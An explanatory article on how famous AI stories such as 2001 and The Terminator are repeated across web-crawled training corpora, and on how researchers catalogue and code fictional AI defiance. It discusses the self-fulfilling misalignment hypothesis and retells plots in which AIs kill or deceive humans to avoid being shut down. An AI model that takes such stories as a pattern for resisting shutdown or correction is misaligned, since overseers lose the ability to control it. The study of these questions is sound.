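# Duplication and popularity weighting of famous AI stories in training corpora

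## What a training corpus is and why the AI stories in it matter

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, called the training corpus, adjusting the model so that its predictions improve. Most of that writing comes from the web, so it includes what people post about films, novels, series and games, some of which are stories about artificial intelligence. People have quoted, summarised, reviewed and joked about *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) for decades, but they have written little about most AI stories.

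A film catalogue lists *The Terminator* once, but a crawl of the web may hold thousands of pages about it. A model trained on the crawl therefore gets a very different selection of AI stories than a person working through the catalogue would, and some researchers suspect that this selection affects how the model behaves.

### From web pages to a trained model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model's only task in this stage is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla study of web data in AI, describes the resulting model as essentially a massive prediction machine that continues whatever sequence a user gives it.

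Take a line from *2001*: "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." Given everything up to "do", the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The passage goes on with "that", so the training procedure slightly changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make "that" more probable in the same position. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A *p* of 0.25 costs 1.39, a *p* of 0.9 only 0.11. Training pushes down the total over the whole corpus:

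*L* = −Σ ln *p*(token | the tokens before it)

This sum has one term for each token and no separate terms for whole films or novels. A page that occurs twice contributes two sets of terms, though the terms in the second set are usually smaller because training on the first copy has already improved the model's predictions for that wording. A story's fame therefore affects training only through the amount of text people have written about the story.

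Most of that text comes from web crawlers, programs that follow links and save a copy of each page they reach. The best-known public archive of these pages belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected them since 2008. Baack found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 used some filtered version of this archive. The archive supplied more than 80% of the tokens in the dataset for GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

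The archive contains far less than the whole web, and its crawler favours domains that many other sites link to. It is probably more likely to capture a long-standing fan site than a personal page with few readers, whichever story each discusses. English is the archive's most common language, and by early 2024 some large sites, including Facebook and the *New York Times*, were blocking the crawler from most or all of their pages.

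Common Crawl publishes dated snapshots of web pages, roughly one a month. The August 2026 snapshot contains 2.14 billion pages, which the crawler fetched between 7 and 20 August (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). The October snapshot contains 2.16 billion. In the August snapshot, 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. The other two thirds, about 1.4 billion, had appeared in earlier crawls, although the pages at those addresses may have changed since. A review of *The Terminator* posted in 2012 and never edited could therefore appear in dozens of snapshots with the same wording.

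How many of those copies reach a model depends on the developer. Google built C4, a widely used 2019 corpus, from a single snapshot. Most developers who combine many snapshots remove repeated text before training, a step called deduplication.

Developers also filter out pornography, menu text and other unwanted material from the crawl, then mix what remains with smaller sources that they consider better, such as Wikipedia. They choose how much each source contributes. One complete pass over the data is called an epoch, and training may run for several. Developers can also upsample some documents, which means repeating them more often than others.

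Midtraining and post-training follow pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between the other two, typically on more specialised data such as code, mathematics and worked instructions, mixed with some general text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into something that answers requests. In one common method, people write example answers and rank the model's own attempts, and the developers train the model to produce answers that people rank highly.

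These stages differ greatly in size. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo 3 models. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining and a stage on long documents combined, and 45 billion in post-training. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 97% of the text. The proportions vary between models, and another open model in the same paper had 8 trillion tokens in its first stage and 3.2 trillion in its middle stages. Web writing about films enters mainly through pretraining, and to a lesser extent through midtraining. Developers use post-training to set how the finished system responds, so any influence of the stories on its behaviour would have to persist through that last stage.

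### The plots of *2001* and *The Terminator*

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Stanley Kubrick directed and co-wrote with Arthur C. Clarke, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. HAL reports that an antenna part is about to fail. The astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole find nothing wrong with it, Mission Control concludes that HAL has made an error, and the two men agree in private to disconnect HAL if the error is confirmed. HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole outside the ship, switches off the life support of three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let Bowman back in, saying that the plan to disconnect it endangers the mission. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL's memory piece by piece while HAL pleads with him to stop. The film leaves HAL's motive ambiguous, but Clarke's novel explains that HAL could not reconcile its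 general instruction to report information accurately with its orders to hide the voyage's true purpose from Bowman and Poole.

In James Cameron's *The Terminator*, the company Cyberdyne Systems builds a defence network called Skynet for the United States military. Skynet becomes intelligent, decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war, after which its machines hunt the survivors. In 2029, when a human resistance led by John Connor is close to defeating it, Skynet sends a cyborg assassin, the Terminator, back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother, Sarah, before he is born. A resistance soldier dies protecting her, and she crushes the cyborg in a hydraulic press. The 1991 sequel explains that when Skynet became self-aware, its operators panicked and tried to shut it down, and it launched its missiles in response.

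Both stories contain an AI that kills people when they try to switch it off. A plot element that recurs from story to story is a trope, and the tropes that bear most directly on real systems concern what an AI character does when humans give it orders or try to stop it. The two films are less alike in other respects. HAL claims to be protecting a mission that humans gave it, while Skynet turns on everyone. A plot summary includes nearly all of these details, whereas a joke that borrows HAL's refusal at the airlock includes only a fragment of them.

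### Self-fulfilling misalignment

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users do not want. In March 2025, Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, suggested one possible cause in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He hypothesized that pretraining a powerful model on a blog post which argues that powerful models will probably have bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals itself. The misalignment would be "self-fulfilling" because the blog post would help cause what it predicts.

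Turner worried that repeated training on text in which AIs deceive might strengthen whatever inside the model produces deception by an AI. Several readers objected that a capable system would find out about deception anyway, however carefully its developers cleaned the data. Turner answered that this missed the point, because his claim was about what a model tends to do rather than what it knows.

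His main example was a blog post. *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, applies the same reasoning to fiction and names *2001* and "Terminator-esque stories" as possible influences. It suggests that because a model continues a prompt in the way that best fits patterns in its training data, a prompt that resembles the set-up of a story about a scheming machine may lead the model to continue as such stories usually do. On this account, the model can fill the role set up by the prompt without any desire to scheme.

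The hypothesis leaves open how the effect, if it exists, depends on the quantity of text. Popularity matters only if more text has more effect. If a single account of a murderous computer were enough, the fame of *2001* would make no difference. Martin Randall, commenting on the post, remarked that once a work like *2001* has been published, a raw human corpus with no such material is no longer an option. Turner addressed quantity in a disclaimer he added after criticism from Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, who feared that people would use the idea to blame those who write about AI risk. Turner said that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions, and doubted that self-censorship could be large enough to matter amongst "the trillions of other tokens in the training corpus". He was judging the effect of a few writers holding back. Decades of public comment on two famous films may be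 a large enough share of the corpus to matter, but finding out requires a count.

### Works, documents and trained text

Several quantities can be mistaken for the amount of AI fiction in a corpus. Transformer refers to "thousands, likely millions" of stories, research and discussions about rogue AI on the internet. This is a reasonable impression of scale, but it counts films, forum threads and research papers together, and nobody could use it to work out how much text about any one story a model has trained on.

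Counting works means counting each title once. Kubrick's film is one work, Clarke's novel is another, and a novel that sold two hundred copies counts as much as either. This count is the right one for studying what writers have imagined, such as the fraction of AI stories in which the machine turns against its makers. It doesn't measure how often anyone mentions those stories.

The document count is the number of pages or files in which a story appears. Most of these contain derivative text, meaning text about a work or taken from it, ranging from complete scripts to passing references. The count depends heavily on the rule for inclusion. A detailed review of *The Terminator* clearly qualifies, but a product announcement with "Skynet" in one reader's comment may not, and a loose rule will include many such pages. Copies of the same page from different snapshots also inflate the count. Length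 doesn't affect it, so a full screenplay and a one-line joke each count as one document.

The amount of text about a story that a model trains on is the number of tokens about it that pass through the model during training, counting repeats. This can differ greatly from the amount the developers have stored. For the midtraining of Olmo 3, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers had a pool of higher-quality web pages with 1.32 trillion tokens in 965 million documents. They used 22.4 billion tokens from 18.3 million documents, or about 1.7% of the text. From a second web source, rich in science and mathematics, they used 4.99 billion of 5.21 billion tokens, or about 96%. If the general pool had contained 10,000 pages about *The Terminator*, and selection had been random with respect to topic, the developers would have used about 190 of them in this stage. They may well have used others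 in pretraining.

Two stories can rank in opposite orders depending on whether we count documents or trained text. Suppose a corpus holds a thousand twenty-word jokes about a famous film and one little-known novel of 100,000 words, and the developer trains on the novel three times because it comes from a collection of books. The film leads by a thousand documents to one, but the novel leads by 300,000 words of trained text to 20,000. Yet only a few pages of the novel may cover the moment when its AI refuses an order, while a twenty-word joke about HAL at the airlock contains little except the refusal. Measuring how much a model has trained on a particular trope requires counting the text that carries the trope, which for the novel might be 2,000 words, or 6,000 after three passes.

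## What a count of distinct AI stories shows

A distinct work is one film, novel, series or game, counted once however much people write about it. Suppose a third of distinct AI stories contain a murderous computer, but two thirds of the text about AI stories is about those stories. The gap would come from how much people write about them, and nobody could detect it without counting the works. To do that, researchers have to list the works, decide what a single entry covers and record what the AI does in each one. Several research groups have done part of this, and their results give very different impressions of how fictional AIs behave.

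### Existing catalogues of fictional AIs

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), from Google DeepMind and Princeton University, has the longest of these lists, with 824 entries: 215 under films, 313 under television, 201 under other fiction, and 95 non-fiction books about AI and technology. The researchers had a language model produce the list from memory. Then, without giving it the scripts or novels, they had it recall the moments in each work when an AI or robot made a decision, and describe the situation, what the character did and what else it could have done. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

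Their best-known result is that the decisions fictional AIs actually made agreed with human judgement only 21.2% of the time. This figure rests on six works, not 824. Three people labelled 264 answers to 51 questions drawn from *2001*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, Isaac Asimov's short story *Runaround* and *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's non-fiction book about the dangers of advanced AI. The 21.2% uses only answers on which all three people agreed. If each question includes at most one decision the character really made, the figure must be 7 decisions out of 33, because no other fraction with a denominator of 51 or less rounds to 21.2%. In that case, changing the verdict on three decisions could have moved the figure by nine percentage points.

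The model also got some plots wrong. In its version, Skynet launches a nuclear strike to preserve life on the planet, whereas in the film Skynet sees humans as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge this error and argue that an invented dilemma works just as well for testing how current models judge such situations. That is reasonable, but such errors make the dataset a poor record of the stories' plots.

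*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) gives a much more positive picture. The researchers chose 115 fictional AIs with the help of seven specialists (six critics and one writer) from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan. Two experts then scored each AI in steps from 0 to 1 on nine characteristics: friendliness to humans, generality, consciousness, language, learning, network connection, physical presence, human shape, and whether it acts as part of a crowd.

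A statistical grouping of the scores produced four types: 46 human-like characters, 26 "buddies" such as intelligent vehicles, 25 systems that serve as infrastructure, and 18 simple machines. Average friendliness was 0.84 for the human-like characters, 0.82 for infrastructure, 0.58 for machines and 0.56 for buddies, or about 0.73 across all 115. The grouping classes HAL as a buddy and Skynet as infrastructure, one of the two friendliest types.

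These results can both be right because the friendliness score describes a character's general attitude to people, while the 21.2% concerns decisions at critical moments in the plot. For example, HAL runs the ship, plays chess with Poole and wishes him a happy birthday before anything goes wrong, but a list of critical decisions leaves most of that out. Neither number is the share of AI stories in which the machine turns against humans, and none of the nine characteristics measures whether an AI obeys people.

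Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) come closer to the subject of defiance in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*. They searched IMDb for keywords related to robots and artificial intelligence, found 113 films, and collected 565 pages of plot synopses. They then used a program called Alceste to group passages with similar vocabulary, which produced six classes. They named the largest "antagonist", with 27% of the classified passages, and the next "support", with 22%. The other four cover relations between humans and their creations, missions to save society, systems of rules, and governments and other institutions.

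The percentages are shares of synopsis text, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than a film with a short one. The 27% for the "antagonist" class therefore doesn't mean that the AI is the enemy in 27% of AI films. The words that distinguish that class include "grab", "fire", "door", "shoot", "gun" and "truck", which would fit almost any chase scene. The *Terminator* films dominate the class, and *Star Wars* dominates "support".

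A more recent study, described in the University of Tsukuba's January 2026 announcement *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction*, compared AI characters across films, animation, literature and games. The researchers found roles ranging from simple tools to supporters, collaborative partners and autonomous agents with their own goals. The announcement includes neither the number of works nor the rule for choosing them. It is good evidence that fiction contains friendly and cooperative AIs as well as hostile ones, but not of how common each kind is.

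### Popularity affects which works get listed

Counting each title once removes most of the effect of fame, but well-known works are still more likely to be on the list.

This is clearest when a language model makes the list. A title that appears often in the training text is easier for the model to produce than one that appears twice, so asking it to name AI stories partly measures the very thing the catalogue is supposed to exclude. Sermanet and colleagues started from a few broad categories with some examples, then repeatedly asked the model to add whatever was missing. The final list has 35 entries for *Doctor Who* and its companion programme. It has 16 for *The Sandman*, a fantasy comic about the lord of dreams, and six for Ursula Le Guin's Earthsea books, which are about wizards. It looks as though the model, pressed for more titles, worked through the output of famous series and authors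 whether or not there was an AI in it. Meanwhile a novel about a disobedient computer that sold two hundred copies had little chance of inclusion. (The many Asimov stories are weaker evidence, because the researchers' instructions asked for them.)

Selection by human experts can also favour famous works. One of the three criteria Osawa and colleagues gave their specialists was social impact, which favours such works by design. The researchers also allowed obscure AIs with unusual features and asked for a spread of dates and media, but 107 of the 115 AIs come from Japan or the United States, a bias they acknowledge.

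The specialists' rule of including the original where several AIs were alike also distorts the count. If fifty later novels had copied HAL, the catalogue would contain HAL and leave out the fifty, so it would understate how many writers have used that plot. The rule suits a study of the range of AIs that writers have imagined, but not an estimate of how often each one occurs.

A keyword search can find only films that somebody has tagged, so it is less neutral than it seems. IMDb's keywords come from its users, and a film that few people have seen has fewer people to tag it. Peiro and colleagues tried to find every film about AI and found 113, little more than half the number of film entries in *SciFi-Benchmark*. Some researchers choose well-known titles instead. *Metaphors of Symbiosis* (Molesworth and colleagues, 2025) interprets 15 "popular SF movies", including *2001*, *RoboCop* and *WALL-E*,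 to find new ways of thinking about AI in organisations. Familiar films suit that purpose, but these 15 are far from typical of AI fiction.

The obvious remedy is to draw works at random from a bibliography that includes obscure titles, then read or watch them. That would be slow and expensive, and none of these studies did it. Their lists are best understood as catalogues of fairly well-known AI fiction, though they still cover stories much more evenly than the web does.

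### Sequels, adaptations and collections

Peiro and colleagues list six *Terminator* films separately, so the franchise makes up 5.3% of their 113 films. If they had treated it as one work and changed nothing else, it would have been one of 108, or 0.9%. *Star Wars* has ten entries. Studios make sequels to films that sold well, so popularity can increase a story's weight even when each title counts equally.

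Merging the sequels would cause a worse problem, because they often reverse what the AI does. The Terminator hunts Sarah Connor in the first film and protects her son in the second. In *2010: The Year We Make Contact*, the sequel to *2001*, HAL's creator tells it the truth about the danger it is in, and HAL helps the crew escape even though it will be destroyed. A single entry for either franchise would have to describe an AI that behaves in opposite ways. It is better to count each film as a distinct work and note how many belong to the same franchise.

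The same rule counts a novel and its film as two works. Only Clarke's novel settles HAL's motive, so a careful coder might describe that motive differently depending on which version they used. Osawa and colleagues credit HAL to Clarke, while Peiro and colleagues analyse a synopsis of the film. *SciFi-Benchmark* lists both *Blade Runner* and the Philip K. Dick novel it is based on, but has only one entry for *2001*.

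A count also needs a rule for series and collections. Counting *Doctor Who* once, as a single series, keeps it from dominating the list but leaves out dozens of separate AI plots. *SciFi-Benchmark* includes both Asimov's book *I, Robot* and each of the nine stories in it, so the same text appears twice. A catalogue should count either the book or the stories, not both. *SciFi-Benchmark* also contains errors. It lists *Aliens* a second time as "Alien 2" and *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* three times.

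### Coding defiance and obedience

Once the list exists, someone has to record what happens in each work. Three codes cover the plots that matter most here:

- **Wrongful defiance**: an AI disobeys humans or resists their attempts to stop it, and the story presents this as wrong.
- **Obedience**: an AI does what humans order, or lets them stop it.
- **Rightful disobedience**: an AI defies humans, and the story presents it as right to do so.

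HAL seems an easy case of wrongful defiance. It murders crew members and refuses an order to let Bowman back into the ship. The three raters for *SciFi-Benchmark* agreed that HAL should open the door and explain itself, and they rejected every option that kept Bowman outside.

But HAL is also following orders when it hides the voyage's purpose from the two astronauts. It obeys one group of humans and defies another, so a coder has to record whose orders are involved. Osawa and colleagues noticed the same pattern among their buddy-type AIs, some of which go out of control because the orders humans give them create dilemmas.

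*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) fits all three codes. Skynet's missile launch is wrongful defiance, although the audience learns of it from a short conversation. The resistance has captured a Terminator, reprogrammed it and sent it back to protect the young John Connor. John orders it to stop killing people, and it complies. At the end it decides that it must be destroyed, because someone could use its components to build Skynet. John orders it to stay, but it refuses and has Sarah lower it into molten steel. The film treats this as a noble act, so it counts as rightful disobedience, even though the machine is insisting on its own destruction.

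The computer analysis of synopses misses all of this. Peiro and colleagues illustrate the "antagonist" class with a passage in which this Terminator pushes John to safety and shoots the machine that is trying to kill him. The program matched the passage to the class by its vocabulary, and a description of a rescuer with a shotgun uses much the same words as a description of an attacker.

In *WALL-E* (2008), a robot whose job is to compact rubbish finds a seedling and keeps it. No human is present to give an order, so this is disobedience only if the robot's assigned task counts as a standing instruction. *SciFi-Benchmark* treats it as one, describing WALL-E's programming as requiring it to treat the plant as debris. All three raters approved of saving the seedling, but they did not all agree about whether obeying and crushing it would also have been acceptable.

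The film's other important AI is closer to HAL. Auto, the autopilot of the ship where humanity now lives, has a secret order never to return to Earth, given by the head of the company that built the ship. When the captain decides to go home, Auto locks him in his quarters and tries to get rid of the plant.

| Film | Wrongful defiance | Obedience | Rightful disobedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* | HAL kills crew members and shuts Bowman out | HAL hides the voyage's purpose, as ordered | None |
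| *Terminator 2* | Skynet launches its missiles to avoid being shut down | The Terminator stops killing people when John orders it to | The Terminator goes to its destruction against John's order |
| *WALL-E* | Auto imprisons the captain to stop the return to Earth | Auto follows the company's secret order | WALL-E saves the plant it should have compacted |

The rule for turning these entries into a count can greatly change the result. If a coder records every trope in a work, all three films (100%) contain wrongful defiance. If the coder records only the main AI character's most important choice, the figure drops to 33%, because only HAL's central choice is wrongful defiance. The first rule measures how many works contain a trope at all, while the second is closer to what a viewer would say the film is about. Under the first rule, the percentages for different tropes can add up to more than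 100, so they aren't comparable with percentages from the second.

It also makes sense to record obedience only where the order matters to the plot, as when HAL follows an order to keep a secret and people die as a result. Nearly every fictional AI carries out some instruction, such as opening a door, and a code that applies to nearly every work is useless for comparing them.

*SciFi-Benchmark* includes one attempt to count disobedience directly. A language model reviewed 13,058 moments from 783 works and tagged the behaviour of AIs that made bad decisions. "Lacks empathy" accounted for 18.4% and "deceptive" for 12.0%, but "disobedience" for only 1.5%. These figures don't show that defiance is rare in AI fiction. The unit is a moment, so a long series can contribute far more than a film, and a scene like the one at the airlock could equally have been tagged "lacks empathy". The "disobedience"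 tag also covers both rightful and wrongful disobedience. One of its examples is Vendata, a character in the cartoon *The Venture Bros.* who ignores an order to capture a man and helps him escape.

To separate the two kinds, a coder must judge what the story endorses, which is difficult for some stories. The replicants in *Blade Runner* are artificial people made for dangerous labour who mutiny and escape to Earth. One of them kills the man who designed him and later saves the life of the policeman sent to hunt him. Audiences have argued about these characters for decades, and two coders might well disagree about them. Osawa and colleagues had two experts score the AIs in their study on traits such as how human they look, and got an agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Agreement about whether a story approves of a mutiny would probably be lower, and a catalogue that used these codes should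 report the figure.

None of these studies sorts its works into wrongful defiance, obedience and rightful disobedience, so the share of AI stories in each category is unknown. For now, any calculation of how fame changes those shares has to start from an invented catalogue of, say, 100 works.

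## The kinds of text that grow around a famous story

A catalogue of works leaves out the text derived from them. For *2001*, this includes complete scripts, reviews, lists of quotations and jokes about voice assistants. These texts differ in length, in whether people copied them or wrote them from scratch, and in how much a reader could learn from them about what the AI did and why.

### From full scripts to passing references

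The lengths below are rough estimates for English text, and plenty of individual texts fall outside them.

| Kind | Usual length in words | Copied or freshly written | How much of the plot it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text or script | 10,000–30,000 for a script, 50,000–150,000 for a novel | Copied | All or nearly all |
| Verbatim quotation | 5–50 | Copied, sometimes with errors | One moment |
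| Plot summary | 20–2,500 | Some fresh, some copied | The main events, often without motives |
| Review or essay | 500–5,000 | Mostly fresh | Anything from none to most |
| Fan wiki page | 200–5,000 | A mixture | Most, often from several versions of the story |
| Fan fiction | 100 to over 100,000 | Fresh | Varies, and the writer may change it |
| Passing reference | 1–20 | Fresh, around a borrowed name | Almost none |
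| Meme | 5–60 | Copied, often with one part changed | One moment or none |

Some versions of a script leave out crucial events. *2001* has little dialogue, and HAL kills Poole and the three hibernating crew members without anyone speaking. A transcript of the soundtrack would contain HAL's refusal at the airlock but not the killings. A screenplay with scene descriptions would contain both, though perhaps not in the form that audiences saw. In early drafts, HAL breaks down because of its secret orders, as in Clarke's novel. Kubrick dropped this explanation from the film, but at least one early draft circulates widely, so a page that offers "the script" may still include it.

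Plot summaries usually pack the most plot into the fewest words. The synopses that Peiro and colleagues collected average five pages per film, while a television listing may be a single sentence. Two people who summarise a film in their own words produce independent retellings that share events and names but little wording. Other people paste an existing summary into a blog or shop page, so the same paragraph ends up on many sites.

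A long essay about *2001* may hardly mention HAL, the film's disobedient computer. Critics have read the film through Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, compared the voyage to human conception, and interpreted the monolith (the black slab that appears throughout the film) as a cinema screen turned on its side. A 3,000-word essay on any of these subjects would add a lot of text about *2001* to a corpus, but possibly none about HAL.

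Fan wikis are encyclopedias that enthusiasts write about a fictional world. A wiki page on HAL can draw on four novels by Clarke and two films, so it may cover the murders, the conflicting orders and HAL's later sacrifice together. Enthusiasts also write fan fiction, new stories about existing characters that can depart from the original plot, for example by having HAL open the pod bay doors when asked.

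Passing references are the shortest kind. Someone who comments that a new traffic-control system "sounds like Skynet" borrows the name to express unease about something else. Neither the writer nor the reader needs to have seen *The Terminator* for the comment to make sense.

### Naming a story and telling it

A text names a story if it contains a title, character name or other expression that identifies the work. It tells the story if a reader who had never heard of the work could learn what the AI did by reading the text. For a story about defiance, the reader must be able to learn what the humans wanted and how the AI responded. The AI's reason is additional information, which many texts omit.

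The comment about traffic control names a story but doesn't describe its plot. A plot summary normally does both. An email that ends "I'll be back on Monday" does neither, although it contains "I'll be back," the most famous line in *The Terminator*.

Texts that retell a story without naming it are easy to overlook, because no title or character name identifies the story. For *Experimental narratives*, Beguš (2023) collected 250 examples by giving American crowdworkers a short opening to continue. In it, a human creates an artificial human, and then either the creator or somebody else falls in love with it. This is the plot of the Pygmalion myth, in which a sculptor falls in love with his statue, but the opening doesn't mention Pygmalion. One man had the film *Ex Machina* in mind when he began. He wrote about David, who lives with an artificial copy of Amy, the woman he lost in a fire. A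 search for "Ex Machina" or "Pygmalion" could easily miss a story like his.

Beguš's experiment shows how loosely a retelling can be tied to any particular work. Because she supplied the plot, it can't show how often people tell that plot without prompting. New writing can also include copied text. Participants copied material from websites in 11 of the 250 responses, although the task was to continue a story.

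The newcomer test is useful for classifying texts, but a language model isn't a newcomer. By the time it trains on the comment "sounds like Skynet", it may already have trained on hundreds of plot summaries, and the name alone could be enough to connect the comment to them. *Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024) provides indirect evidence that names matter in this way. It tested three language models on passages from well-known television series, films and novels, with tasks such as working out who was speaking. Replacing the characters' names, for example changing Sheldon and Amy to Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang, reduced the models' accuracy by as much as 45% but changed people's accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points.

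The models were also worse at identifying which work a passage came from when the names were different. They seem to have relied on the names to retrieve memorised text. However, Jiang and Ferraro removed names from passages that told part of a story, and did not test a name with no story around it. It is unclear whether "Skynet" in a comment has a similar effect to a full account of Skynet's war, so a careful count should record the two separately.

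### HAL's refusal in four versions

The scene at the airlock shows how much a reader can gain or lose from one kind of text to another. These four invented examples are typical of what people post:

- **Quotation list:** "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." (HAL 9000)
- **Plot summary:** "The ship's computer, HAL, kills Poole. When Bowman returns with the body, HAL refuses to open the pod bay doors, and he has to get in through the emergency airlock."
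- **Review:** "HAL's general instruction was to report information accurately, but its superiors had ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. With the crew dead, it would have nobody left to lie to. When it shuts Bowman out, it is trying to escape a contradiction that people created."
- **Joke:** "I asked my voice assistant to turn off the lights and it said, 'I'm sorry, Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that.' I'm sleeping in the car tonight."

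A newcomer would learn from the nine-word quotation that someone called HAL 9000 won't do something for Dave, but not that HAL is a computer, that Dave has given it an order, or that he is stuck outside a spacecraft. Including Dave's previous line, "Open the pod bay doors, HAL", would supply the order. In 2005, a jury of 1,500 film artists, critics and historians chose that line, but not HAL's reply, for the American Film Institute's list of 100 movie quotations.

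The plot summary conveys HAL's defiance clearly but gives no reason for it. One more clause could fairly say that HAL acted "to avoid being disconnected" or "to protect the mission". The first would present HAL as a machine protecting itself, while the second would suggest excessive loyalty to a human goal.

Of the four texts, only the review gives a reason for HAL's behavior. That reason comes from Clarke's novels, not from HAL's lines at the airlock, and it shifts much of the responsibility to the people who gave the orders. In Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, Heywood Floyd, the official in charge of the mission, gives the order to keep the secret, but in the film of that book the White House does.

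The joke doesn't name *2001* or HAL, but it tells a tiny story in which an AI refuses an order from its owner. The AI gives no reason, and the only harm is that the owner sleeps badly. Readers who know the film will recognise the threat, though newcomers may not know who Dave is. The joke is the only version in which the AI resembles a product that people use at home. That could make it more relevant to what a model learns about how assistants behave than its length suggests, though this is speculation.

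### Which lines people quote

Quotation lists tend to favour lines that make sense without the plot. In *You had me at hello*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012) studied the scripts of about 1,000 films. They treated a line as memorable if IMDb users had listed it among a film's memorable quotes. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the scene, they paired each of about 2,200 memorable lines with an unlisted line of the same length, spoken by the same character at nearly the same point in the film.

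Memorable lines used more unusual words. In about 60% of pairs, a statistical model of newspaper English gave the memorable line a lower probability than its partner. The memorable lines had ordinary grammar, however, and were easier to move to a new setting. When the two lines had different numbers of third-person pronouns, such as "he" or "they", the memorable one had fewer in 64% of cases. It also tended to have fewer past-tense verbs. Such pronouns and verbs usually refer to people or events the audience already knows about, so a line without them needs less explanation.

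These tendencies are moderate, since chance would give 50%, but they were strong enough for people to notice. About 11,300 people took an online version of the test and picked the memorable line 72% of the time on average. In an earlier pilot, six people who judged only films they had not seen averaged 78%.

HAL's refusal fits the pattern. It has no third-person pronoun and no past tense, and "that" can stand for almost any request. The researchers' main comparison would exclude it, though, because it is two sentences long and they compared single sentences. HAL's explanation, that the mission is too important to let Bowman jeopardise it, is harder to reuse because it makes sense only if there is a mission. If people prefer lines that are easy to reuse, they will repeat the refusal much more often than the explanation that follows a few seconds later.

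Famous lines from the *Terminator* films reveal even less of the plot. "I'll be back" and "Hasta la vista, baby" are both on the American Film Institute's list. The Terminator says "I'll be back" after someone at a police station refuses to let it in. A newcomer couldn't learn from either line that the speaker is a machine, let alone that Skynet turned against the people who built it.

Portable lines are also difficult to count. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues tried using the number of search results as a second measure of memorability. Searching for a line alone returned many pages unrelated to the film, because some famous lines are also ordinary sentences. Adding the title removed most of these pages, but also a large fraction of the genuine quotations, since people rarely name the film when they quote a line everyone knows. The researchers ended up using the counts only to filter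 the IMDb labels. Anyone measuring how often "I'll be back" appears in a training corpus would have the same problem.

### How quotations change as they spread

*Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014) describes how text changed as users copied it from one another's status updates. In one example, 89% of copies were exact and 11% contained a change. Users sometimes added words at the beginning or end, edited the middle, or carried phrases from one message into another. The copied messages averaged 357 characters, much longer than most film quotations, and there was only weak pressure to shorten them, presumably because pasting a long message takes no more effort than pasting a short one.

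If each person copied from the last and 11% of copies changed at every step, only about 31% of texts would keep their original wording after ten steps. Film quotations probably survive better than that, because people can check the film or a quotation list. But someone who quotes from memory can make a mistake without copying anyone. At least 14 of the American Film Institute's 100 quotations have familiar incorrect versions, including "Play it again, Sam", which nobody says in *Casablanca*.

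News quotations also change in both small and large ways. *Multi-Level Modeling of Quotation Families Morphogenesis* (2012) followed quotations through blogs, grouped the variants into families, and classified the changes by whether one version contained another. Shortening a quotation can change its meaning even if every remaining word is accurate, as when someone keeps HAL's refusal and cuts the explanation.

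A small change of wording can matter just as much. HAL's line is often misquoted as "I can't let you do that, Dave." In the film HAL refuses an order, whereas in the misquotation it stops Dave from doing something himself. Both are defiance, but the misquotation gives the machine authority over a person. Someone coding tropes might therefore put the two lines in different categories, although anyone who knows the film would call them the same quotation.

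### Memes and words inside images

A meme is a phrase, picture or format that people copy and adapt. Some memes are plain text, like the status updates, and enter a corpus as easily as any other writing, but many are pictures with words on them. *Entropy and complexity unveil the landscape of memes evolution* (2021) reports that visual memes doubled about every six months while their content became more complex. That rate can't have continued for long, because ten years of it would mean a million-fold increase, but visual memes are now a large part of how people share jokes.

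Much of this growth never reaches a text corpus. Developers who build one from web pages normally take the text from each page's code. For an image, the code contains the file's address and sometimes a short description for people who can't see it, but not the words inside the picture. If someone posts a picture of HAL's red camera eye with the refusal printed underneath, the corpus may receive only the words "HAL meme", without any of the story, unless a caption or description repeats the joke.

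People sometimes transcribe the words in a meme for blind readers or quote them in comments, which can bring them into a text corpus. Developers can also extract the words with text-recognition software, and a model that trains on images as well as text can get them directly. Otherwise, a count of memes online will overstate how much text they add to a corpus, especially for a character as recognisable as HAL, whose image may need no caption.

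### How derivative text changes the trope

People who write about a story also interpret it. The critic John Thurman compares HAL to Frankenstein's monster and treats its single eye as a deformity that hints at its true character. Roger Ebert observed that HAL acts more human than any of the astronauts. An essay that follows Thurman will probably present the killings as the act of a monster, making the story a plain case of wrongful defiance. An essay built on Clarke's explanation would describe the same events but may treat the killings as the result of bad orders, with HAL as partly a victim.

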